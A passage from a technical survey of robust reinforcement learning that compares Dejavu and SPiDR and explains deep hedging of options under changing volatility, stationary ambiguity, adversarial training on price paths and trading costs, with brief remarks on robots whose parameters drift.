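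In three benchmarks that used a second simulator in place of the real system, Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe, and Dejavu achieved higher reward. Tangri and Calliess had to tune SPiDR's $\lambda$ separately for each benchmark by testing it in the second simulator. In one benchmark, the usual starting value of $\lambda$ made the budget impossible to meet, so training could only keep lowering the cost and never optimised the reward.

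Dejavu needs on average between 0.8 and 9.6 million steps of data from the system it is protecting, while SPiDR needs none except for tuning. Dejavu's new policy must also stay similar to the old one, or the weights become too large. Dejavu caps the weights, which can make a policy look safer than it is. In one benchmark, the cap removed about a fifth of the total weight, so the formal guarantee did not strictly hold there, although the deployed policies stayed safe. The guarantee also assumes that the real system's dynamics never change.

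## Option hedging: randomisation in a system that changes

Dejavu's guarantee holds only if the real system's dynamics stay fixed, and most randomised training similarly assumes fixed dynamics within each episode. But in financial markets, the typical size of price movements can change within weeks. Research on options has shown that a policy with memory can gradually lose the robustness it gained from randomisation, and has produced a way to prevent this.

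### Deep hedging

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a future date. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 on that date, and a bank has sold an option with a strike of 105. The bank will owe 5 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. If the bank also buys a quarter of a share, it gains 2.5 when the price rises and loses 2.5 when it falls, so its total cost is 2.5 in both cases. Buying the quarter share to remove the risk is called hedging, and the bank can cover the cost by charging 2.5 for the option.

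The right holding depends on volatility, the typical size of price movements. If the price actually ends at 120, the bank owes 15, and holding a quarter of a share reduces its cost to 10. If the price ends at 80, the bank owes nothing but loses 5 on its holding. Three eighths of a share would have made the cost 7.5 in both cases. Real prices move continually, so a bank has to keep adjusting its holding until the option expires.

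Traders traditionally calculate the holding with the Black–Scholes formula, which treats volatility as a known constant. In 2019 Hans Buehler, Lukas Gonon, Josef Teichmann and Ben Wood proposed deep hedging, in which a neural network chooses the holding. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, report that the financial industry has adopted it widely. A simulator generates price paths, and the network chooses a holding $U_t$ for each day. If $S_t$ is the price and $\psi$ is the option's payoff, the loss on a path is

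$$L=\psi(S)-\sum_t U_t\,(S_t-S_{t-1}).$$

Training minimises a measure of risk such as CVaR. When the simulated price has no trend, trading does not change the average loss, so the network learns to hedge only if the objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

A network trained at one volatility can fail in the same way as the bank in the example. Randomising the volatility helps at first. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) compared a Black–Scholes hedge based on the average volatility with networks trained on randomly drawn volatilities. The networks had much lower losses when the true volatility was far from the average, and slightly higher losses when it was close.

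### How a policy loses its robustness

In that comparison, the networks received no price history before trading began. A policy therefore has no evidence about the volatility on the first day of a path, so training favours a holding that works reasonably well for many values. Each day's price movement adds some evidence. Because the simulator never changes the volatility within a path, the evidence accumulates, and a policy with memory can eventually hedge for a single value. Training rewards this, just as it rewarded the robot hands' policies for using memory to infer a cube's properties.

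A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 describes the limit. Let $X$ be a parameter that the simulator draws once per path, and let $Y_1,Y_2,\dots$ be observations that are independent of one another once $X$ is fixed. If every value of $X$ produces a different distribution of observations, then with probability 1

$$\operatorname{Var}(X\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_t)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

and the probability distribution for $X$ given the observations concentrates on the true value. A weaker result holds for any simulator with a fixed parameter: on average, the remaining variance never increases as observations arrive.

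Mueller and colleagues call uncertainty about the parameter "ambiguity", and they call its disappearance "vanishing ambiguity". Vanishing ambiguity does no harm if the real parameter is constant. But if volatility changes after the policy has settled on an estimate, the policy keeps hedging for the old volatility.

### An investment whose trend reverses

A simpler problem shows the effect in numbers. Each day for ten years, an investor decides how much of an asset to hold. Daily returns are normally distributed, with a volatility of 15% a year and an unknown mean, called the drift. Before seeing any returns, the investor expects a drift of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

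The investor maximises the expected value of $1-e^{-\lambda g}$, where $g$ is the day's gain and $\lambda$ sets the aversion to risk. If the forecast for the next return has mean $m$ and variance $s$, the best holding is

$$U=\frac{m}{\lambda s},$$

so it is nearly proportional to the estimated drift.

Suppose first that the simulator draws the drift once per path. With these numbers, the best estimate after $n$ days is

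$$m=\frac{142\times 10\%+n\times\text{(average observed return, per year)}}{142+n}.$$

The initial belief counts as much as 142 days of data, and every past day has equal weight, however old it is.

In a second simulator, the drift moves a little each day and tends to return to 10%. Mueller and colleagues chose the size of these movements so that the uncertainty they add exactly offsets the information in each new return. The standard deviation of the investor's uncertainty therefore stays at 20 percentage points. In the best estimate of the drift, the weight on a return now halves about every 47 trading days.

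The test uses a drift of 36% a year for five years and −16% for the next five. The formulas give these average estimates:

| Drift per year | Just before the reversal | One year after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 36% | −16% | −16% |
| Estimate if training assumed a fixed drift | 33% | 26% | 10% |
| Estimate if training assumed a moving drift | 22% | −2% | −2% |

The first investor does better for the first five years because their estimate is close to the true drift. After the reversal, this investor still weights the 1,260 earlier days as heavily as the new ones, and on average still holds a losing asset five years later. The second investor's average estimate turns negative after about 160 trading days, but it never gets close to −16% because this investor always allows for the drift returning to normal. In the simulations, the second investor nevertheless does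 substantially better over the full ten years.

Worst-case training does not solve the problem, because if the range of possible drifts includes zero, the policy with the best worst case never invests. Minimising the worst-case regret is less extreme, but it again produces a policy specialised to a fixed drift. Mueller and colleagues show that a policy can keep its total regret over $T$ days below a multiple of $\log T$ by estimating the drift as it goes. A policy that held a clearly wrong amount on a constant share of days would have regret proportional to $T$. The policy that minimises worst-case regret must therefore make such errors on a share of days that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, which means relying on its estimate of the fixed drift. This policy also adapted too slowly in the reversal test.

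### Keeping some uncertainty

The remedy is to train in a simulator whose hidden parameter keeps changing. Let $X_t$ be the parameter on day $t$, and let

$$\pi_t=\mathbb{P}(X_t\in\cdot\mid \text{all observations up to day } t)$$

be the best possible belief about it. Mueller and colleagues say that a simulator has stationary ambiguity if the statistical behaviour of $\pi_t$ is the same for every $t$. Uncertainty may rise in turbulent periods and fall in calm ones, but it must not rise or fall systematically with the time since trading began.

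They show that this condition holds if the parameter and the observations together form a stationary process and the observations extend indefinitely into the past. Stationarity alone is not enough, because a fixed parameter with an infinite history also qualifies. The policy would always know its value exactly, so the uncertainty would be constant at zero. The parameter has to keep changing in a way that the policy cannot fully infer from past observations.

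The main method adds one setting, $\alpha$, to ordinary domain randomisation. Each day, the simulator keeps the current parameter with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise draws a new one from the randomisation distribution. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives one draw per path, and $\alpha=1$ gives a new draw every day. Between draws, the path behaves exactly as in the original simulator. Daily draws also preserve uncertainty, but volatility never persists on the resulting paths. In the linear regulator, drawing a new parameter at every step removed most of the protection for a similar reason.

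The method also needs a warm-up, because a policy that starts with no observations is much more uncertain on its first day than later. The simulator therefore runs for some days before trading starts, and the policy observes prices during that time.

In the Heston model, volatility varies randomly, but programmers commonly start every simulated path at the same volatility. A policy that cannot observe volatility directly can still learn this starting value in training, which makes it overconfident early in each path and less certain later. Drawing the starting volatility from its long-run distribution and adding a warm-up avoids this.

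Withholding the price history from the policy would also preserve uncertainty, but Mueller and colleagues advise against it. A policy given only today's price cannot react properly to high volatility, so it may hedge too little when mistakes are most expensive.

### Three hedging experiments

Mueller and colleagues tested the method on options lasting 64 trading days. They used LSTM policies and an objective that gives the worst outcome about 55 times the weight of the best. In each experiment, they trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with $\alpha=0.01$, which leaves the parameter unchanged throughout the 64 days in about 53% of paths. The training parameters for both policies came from the same distribution.

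The hidden parameter was volatility in the first experiment and the correlation between a share's price and its volatility in the second, where the policy could observe both price and volatility. Both experiments used a straddle, an option that pays the difference between the final and starting prices, whether the price rises or falls. The third experiment used two shares with unknown volatilities and an unknown correlation, and an option that paid any rise in the weaker share.

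In the main test, the policy observed 64 days of prices under one parameter value, which could then change on the day trading began. The table shows risk as a percentage of the starting share price. The last two columns give the combinations of old and new values that most favoured each kind of training.

| Hidden parameter and training | Average, fixed simulator | Average, changing simulator | Best case for changing | Best case for fixed |
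|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, fixed | 10.31 | 10.19 | 16.42 | 5.42 |
| Volatility, changing | 10.33 | 10.15 | 14.94 | 5.93 |
| Price–volatility correlation, fixed | 19.85 | 19.99 | 18.47 | 21.41 |
| Price–volatility correlation, changing | 19.87 | 19.93 | 16.98 | 21.46 |
| Two shares, fixed | 2.61 | 2.66 | 4.77 | 0.81 |
| Two shares, changing | 2.63 | 2.61 | 3.79 | 1.16 |

The policies perform almost the same on average, because large changes are rare even in the changing simulator. In its best cases, the new method cut risk by 9%, 8% and 21%. These percentages understate the effect on the hedge, because the risk figures include the option's expected payoff, which no hedge can remove.

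The policy trained with fixed parameters did worst when volatility was low before trading and high afterwards. A Black–Scholes calculation shows why. If a share is 5% above its starting price with 32 days left, the seller of a straddle should hold 0.83 shares at a volatility of 10% a year, but only 0.39 at 30%. A policy that has settled on 10% therefore holds more than twice the right amount when volatility is 30%. The new method costs most when volatility stays low throughout, because the policy continues to hedge against a rise that doesn't happen.

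Mueller and colleagues also trained small networks to read the volatility estimate from each LSTM's hidden state, much as researchers did with the cube-turning hand. When volatility jumped from 10% to 30%, the estimate in the policy trained with changing parameters moved quickly and its uncertainty rose, while the estimate in the other policy moved more slowly and its uncertainty stayed low.

A fairly wide range of $\alpha$ values, including 0.01, greatly reduced the risk after a change in volatility, with little loss of performance when volatility stayed constant. Very small values gave almost the same results as fixed parameters, and large values increased the risk whether or not volatility changed. The comparisons used only one trained policy of each kind, so the effect of chance in training is unknown. But the same pattern appeared in all three experiments, and again in the volatility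 experiment with a different payoff and a different objective.

### Ten years of real share prices

These simulated tests changed the parameter by design, so they favoured a policy trained to expect changes. Mueller and colleagues therefore also tested their policies on real prices. They used the companies that were in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatility to prices from 2006 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2025. Each option lasted 128 trading days, after a warm-up of 32.

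They tested ten types of option and compared the two networks with two Black–Scholes hedges. One hedge estimated volatility by weighting all past returns equally, and the other gave recent returns more weight.

For four common types (calls, puts, straddles and strangles), all the methods performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the network trained on fixed volatility. For the other six, the network trained on changing volatility always had the lowest risk, often by a substantial margin. The shape of the payoffs may explain the difference. The seller's correct holding always increases with the share price for the first four types, but for the other six it can also decrease, at prices that depend on the volatility. A wrong volatility estimate therefore probably does more damage for those six.

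The team then selected the 10% of periods in which volatility changed most. The network trained on changing volatility again did best overall. On five of the ten options, the network trained on fixed volatility did worse than the Black–Scholes hedge with recent weighting, which suggests that the network's memory adapted too slowly.

The test periods overlap, and large companies' shares tend to move together, so the results provide much less evidence than the same number of independent periods would. Another possible remedy is to fit a new volatility distribution and train a new policy every day. Mueller and colleagues did not test this because it would require a separate policy for every share and date. They expect it would narrow the gap but not always close it, because each new policy would still assume that volatility will not change again.

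### Price paths chosen by an adversary

Changing a parameter prepares a policy only for errors that the simulator can represent. Adversarial training for hedging instead changes the prices directly, much as the adversaries for simulated walkers applied forces to the robot without changing its mass.

He and colleagues limit the changes with the same Wasserstein distance as in the analysis of SPiDR, now between distributions of whole price paths. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two paths, the Wasserstein distance between distributions $\mu$ and $\eta$ is

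$$W_p(\mu,\eta)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing paths from $\mu$ with paths from $\eta$. For price paths, $d$ is the largest difference on any single day. The adversary may choose any distribution within a radius $\delta$ of the training data. With $p=2$, 100 paths and a radius of 0.1, it could move every path by 0.1 or a single path by 1. A separate limit on each path would not allow the second option.

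For a small radius, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N L_n+\delta\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\|g_n\|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on path $n$ and $g_n$ is its gradient with respect to the prices. As in the linear regulator, guarding against a small worst case adds a penalty proportional to the slope. Here the slope is in the prices instead of the model's parameters.

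The attack moves each path in the direction that raises the loss, with larger moves for more sensitive paths, and scales the moves back whenever they exceed the radius. It repeats this 20 times. Training then updates the network on the altered paths, sometimes together with the originals, and the attack runs again on the updated network. For the Heston model with 100,000 paths, this took about ten hours, roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

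Small changes to the price paths considerably increased the loss of an ordinary network. In the Heston model, an attack on prices with a radius of 0.1 raised the CVaR loss by 27%, from 1.93 to 2.45, and a radius of 0.5 raised it to 8.07. For radii below 0.1, the altered paths had average covariances and autocorrelations close to those of the originals, so standard checks on simulated data might not reveal the problem. When a network trained with a radius of 0.1 was attacked at 0.5, its loss was 4.32, compared with 8.07 for the ordinary network. On unaltered paths its loss was 1.98, about 3% more than with ordinary training.

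Adversarial training was most useful when training data were scarce. He et al. trained networks on different numbers of Heston paths and tested them on a million new ones. In this comparison, the adversary altered only the prices.

| Training paths | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, adversarial training | Chosen radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.96 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 0.1 |
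| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.01 |

The team chose each radius by its results on separate validation paths. The best radius shrank as the amount of data grew, as did the confidence ellipsoid for the linear regulator. The test paths came from the same model as the training paths, so the improvement shows that the method reduces overfitting to a small sample. The results followed the same trend when the model's parameters differed from those in training by up to 10%. In the simpler Black–Scholes model, adversarial training lowered the loss by only about 0.1% even with 5,000 paths.

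### Tests on five shares

He and colleagues also tested hedges on the shares of Apple, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway, Google and Microsoft from March 2020, when the pandemic caused sharp price movements. They trained networks on a simulator with fixed parameters and on another with random parameters, each with and without the adversary.

Two tests gave conflicting results for random parameters. On a single price path per share, random parameters improved ordinary training for all five companies. On 300 overlapping 30-day periods per share, ending in September 2021, they made it worse for four of the five. The averages over the five companies in the larger test were:

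| Training | Loss, fixed parameters | Loss, random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.275 | 0.299 |
| Adversarial | 0.218 | 0.308 |

Adversarial training with fixed parameters had the lowest losses for every company, 8% to 42% below those of ordinary training. The adversarial results are averages over six settings, including three radii, so these gains do not come from choosing the best setting afterwards. However, the 300 periods overlap, and only about a dozen of them do not overlap with each other, so they provide less evidence than 300 separate periods would.

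He and colleagues suggest that random parameters did badly because their ranges came from as far back as 2008 and were out of date. The sampling may also be to blame, because the simulator drew new parameters at every time step ($\alpha=1$ in the method of Mueller and colleagues). The result is therefore weak evidence against randomisation that keeps each value for longer.

Other adversaries alter the simulator itself. Yannick Limmer and Blanka Horvath proposed such a method in 2024, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference distribution.

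### Changing the paths and their probabilities

Training data can also contain the right kinds of path in the wrong proportions. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, let the adversary move the paths and also change their probabilities. It multiplies the weight of path $n$ by

$$1+a\,(L_n-\bar L),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss and $a$ is as large as a second limit, $\tau$, allows. This is a softer version of EPOpt, which discards all but the worst runs. With a common measure of how much the weights have changed, the worst-case loss for small limits is approximately

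$$\bar L+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+\sqrt{\tau}\,\sigma.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein radius, $\Upsilon$ measures how sensitive the losses are to small price changes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses across paths. Moving paths therefore penalises sensitivity to price changes within a path, and reweighting them penalises differences in loss between paths.

The main experiment used a Heston market whose drift and long-run volatility changed steadily over eight blocks of simulated paths. The team trained on the first five blocks, chose the limits on the sixth, and tested on the last two. Some policies also gave more weight to recent training paths. The table shows the CVaR loss, averaged over five training runs.

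| Training | Seventh block | Eighth block | Eighth block, recent paths weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 | 8.71 |
| Reweighting only | 7.24 | 8.13 | 7.92 |
| Moving paths only | 7.05 | 7.81 | 7.77 |
| Both | 6.64 | 7.27 | 7.22 |

In the eighth block, reweighting alone reduced risk by 9.6%, moving the paths alone reduced it by 13.1%, and doing both reduced it by 19.2%. Results in that block varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, so it is uncertain which single method works better, but the advantage of combining them is clearer. Average profit fell by about 1%. Extra weight on recent paths helped ordinary training slightly but made little difference to the combined method.

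A second experiment used simulators fitted to real prices of the same five companies, with separate periods for training (2008–2019), validation (2020–2023) and testing (2024–2025). Each company had one training simulator with fixed parameters and one with random parameters, which made ten comparisons. The combined method had lower risk than either single method in all ten, but it beat ordinary training in only six, tied in three and lost in one. In the other four, each single method therefore did worse than ordinary training. The training and validation periods contained more severe price falls than the test period, so preparing for the worst may have been too cautious.

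### The cost of trading

Every trade has a cost, so a hedge that looks good on prices alone may be too expensive to run. He et al. included a 0.5% charge per trade in one set of simulations and found that adversarial training still helped.

In *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, Sakuma (2026) stress-tests hedging policies after training. The test gives extra weight, up to a fixed limit, to the simulated paths on which a policy's trading, borrowing and collateral costs are highest, and calculates how much money the bank should set aside. The method then chooses the cheapest policy whose remaining hedging risk is acceptable. Without the risk condition, it could choose a policy that costs little because it barely hedges.

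Under the strictest risk limit, conventional rules that skip small adjustments performed best in the two simulated markets where trading was easier, and a neural network that also skipped small trades performed best in the one where trading was hardest. Without a rule for skipping small trades, the network traded on nearly every date.

### Robots whose parameters drift

Robots change during use too. Batteries drain, tyres and gears wear, and a robot becomes heavier when it picks up a box. A policy with memory could then rely on an outdated estimate, as the hedging policies did. The cube-turning policy showed signs of this when researchers changed the simulator's parameters or disabled a joint partway through a trial. Han and Feng's safety method reduces its safety margin as its estimate of the dynamics improves, so a sudden change could leave the margin too small.

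Training could include such changes by letting battery strength fall gradually within an episode and the payload change suddenly from time to time, while limb lengths stay fixed. If every parameter could change at any time, training would sacrifice performance for robustness that the policy does not need. A policy without memory has no stored estimate to become outdated, which may be one reason the racing drones' returns hardly changed as their batteries drained.

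The theory of stationary ambiguity does not transfer directly to robots, because it assumes that the policy's actions do not affect what it observes. This is reasonable for small trades that barely move the price, but a robot's observations depend on its actions. It can learn the weight of a box by lifting it, or the friction of a floor by braking, and a policy that avoids those actions learns less. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a robot in a new room, which should explore and become less uncertain over time. Forcing its uncertainty to stay constant would discard useful knowledge.

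Warm-ups are also harder for robots. A trader can read last month's prices before trading, but a robot has to move to collect informative data, and its first movements may make it fall.
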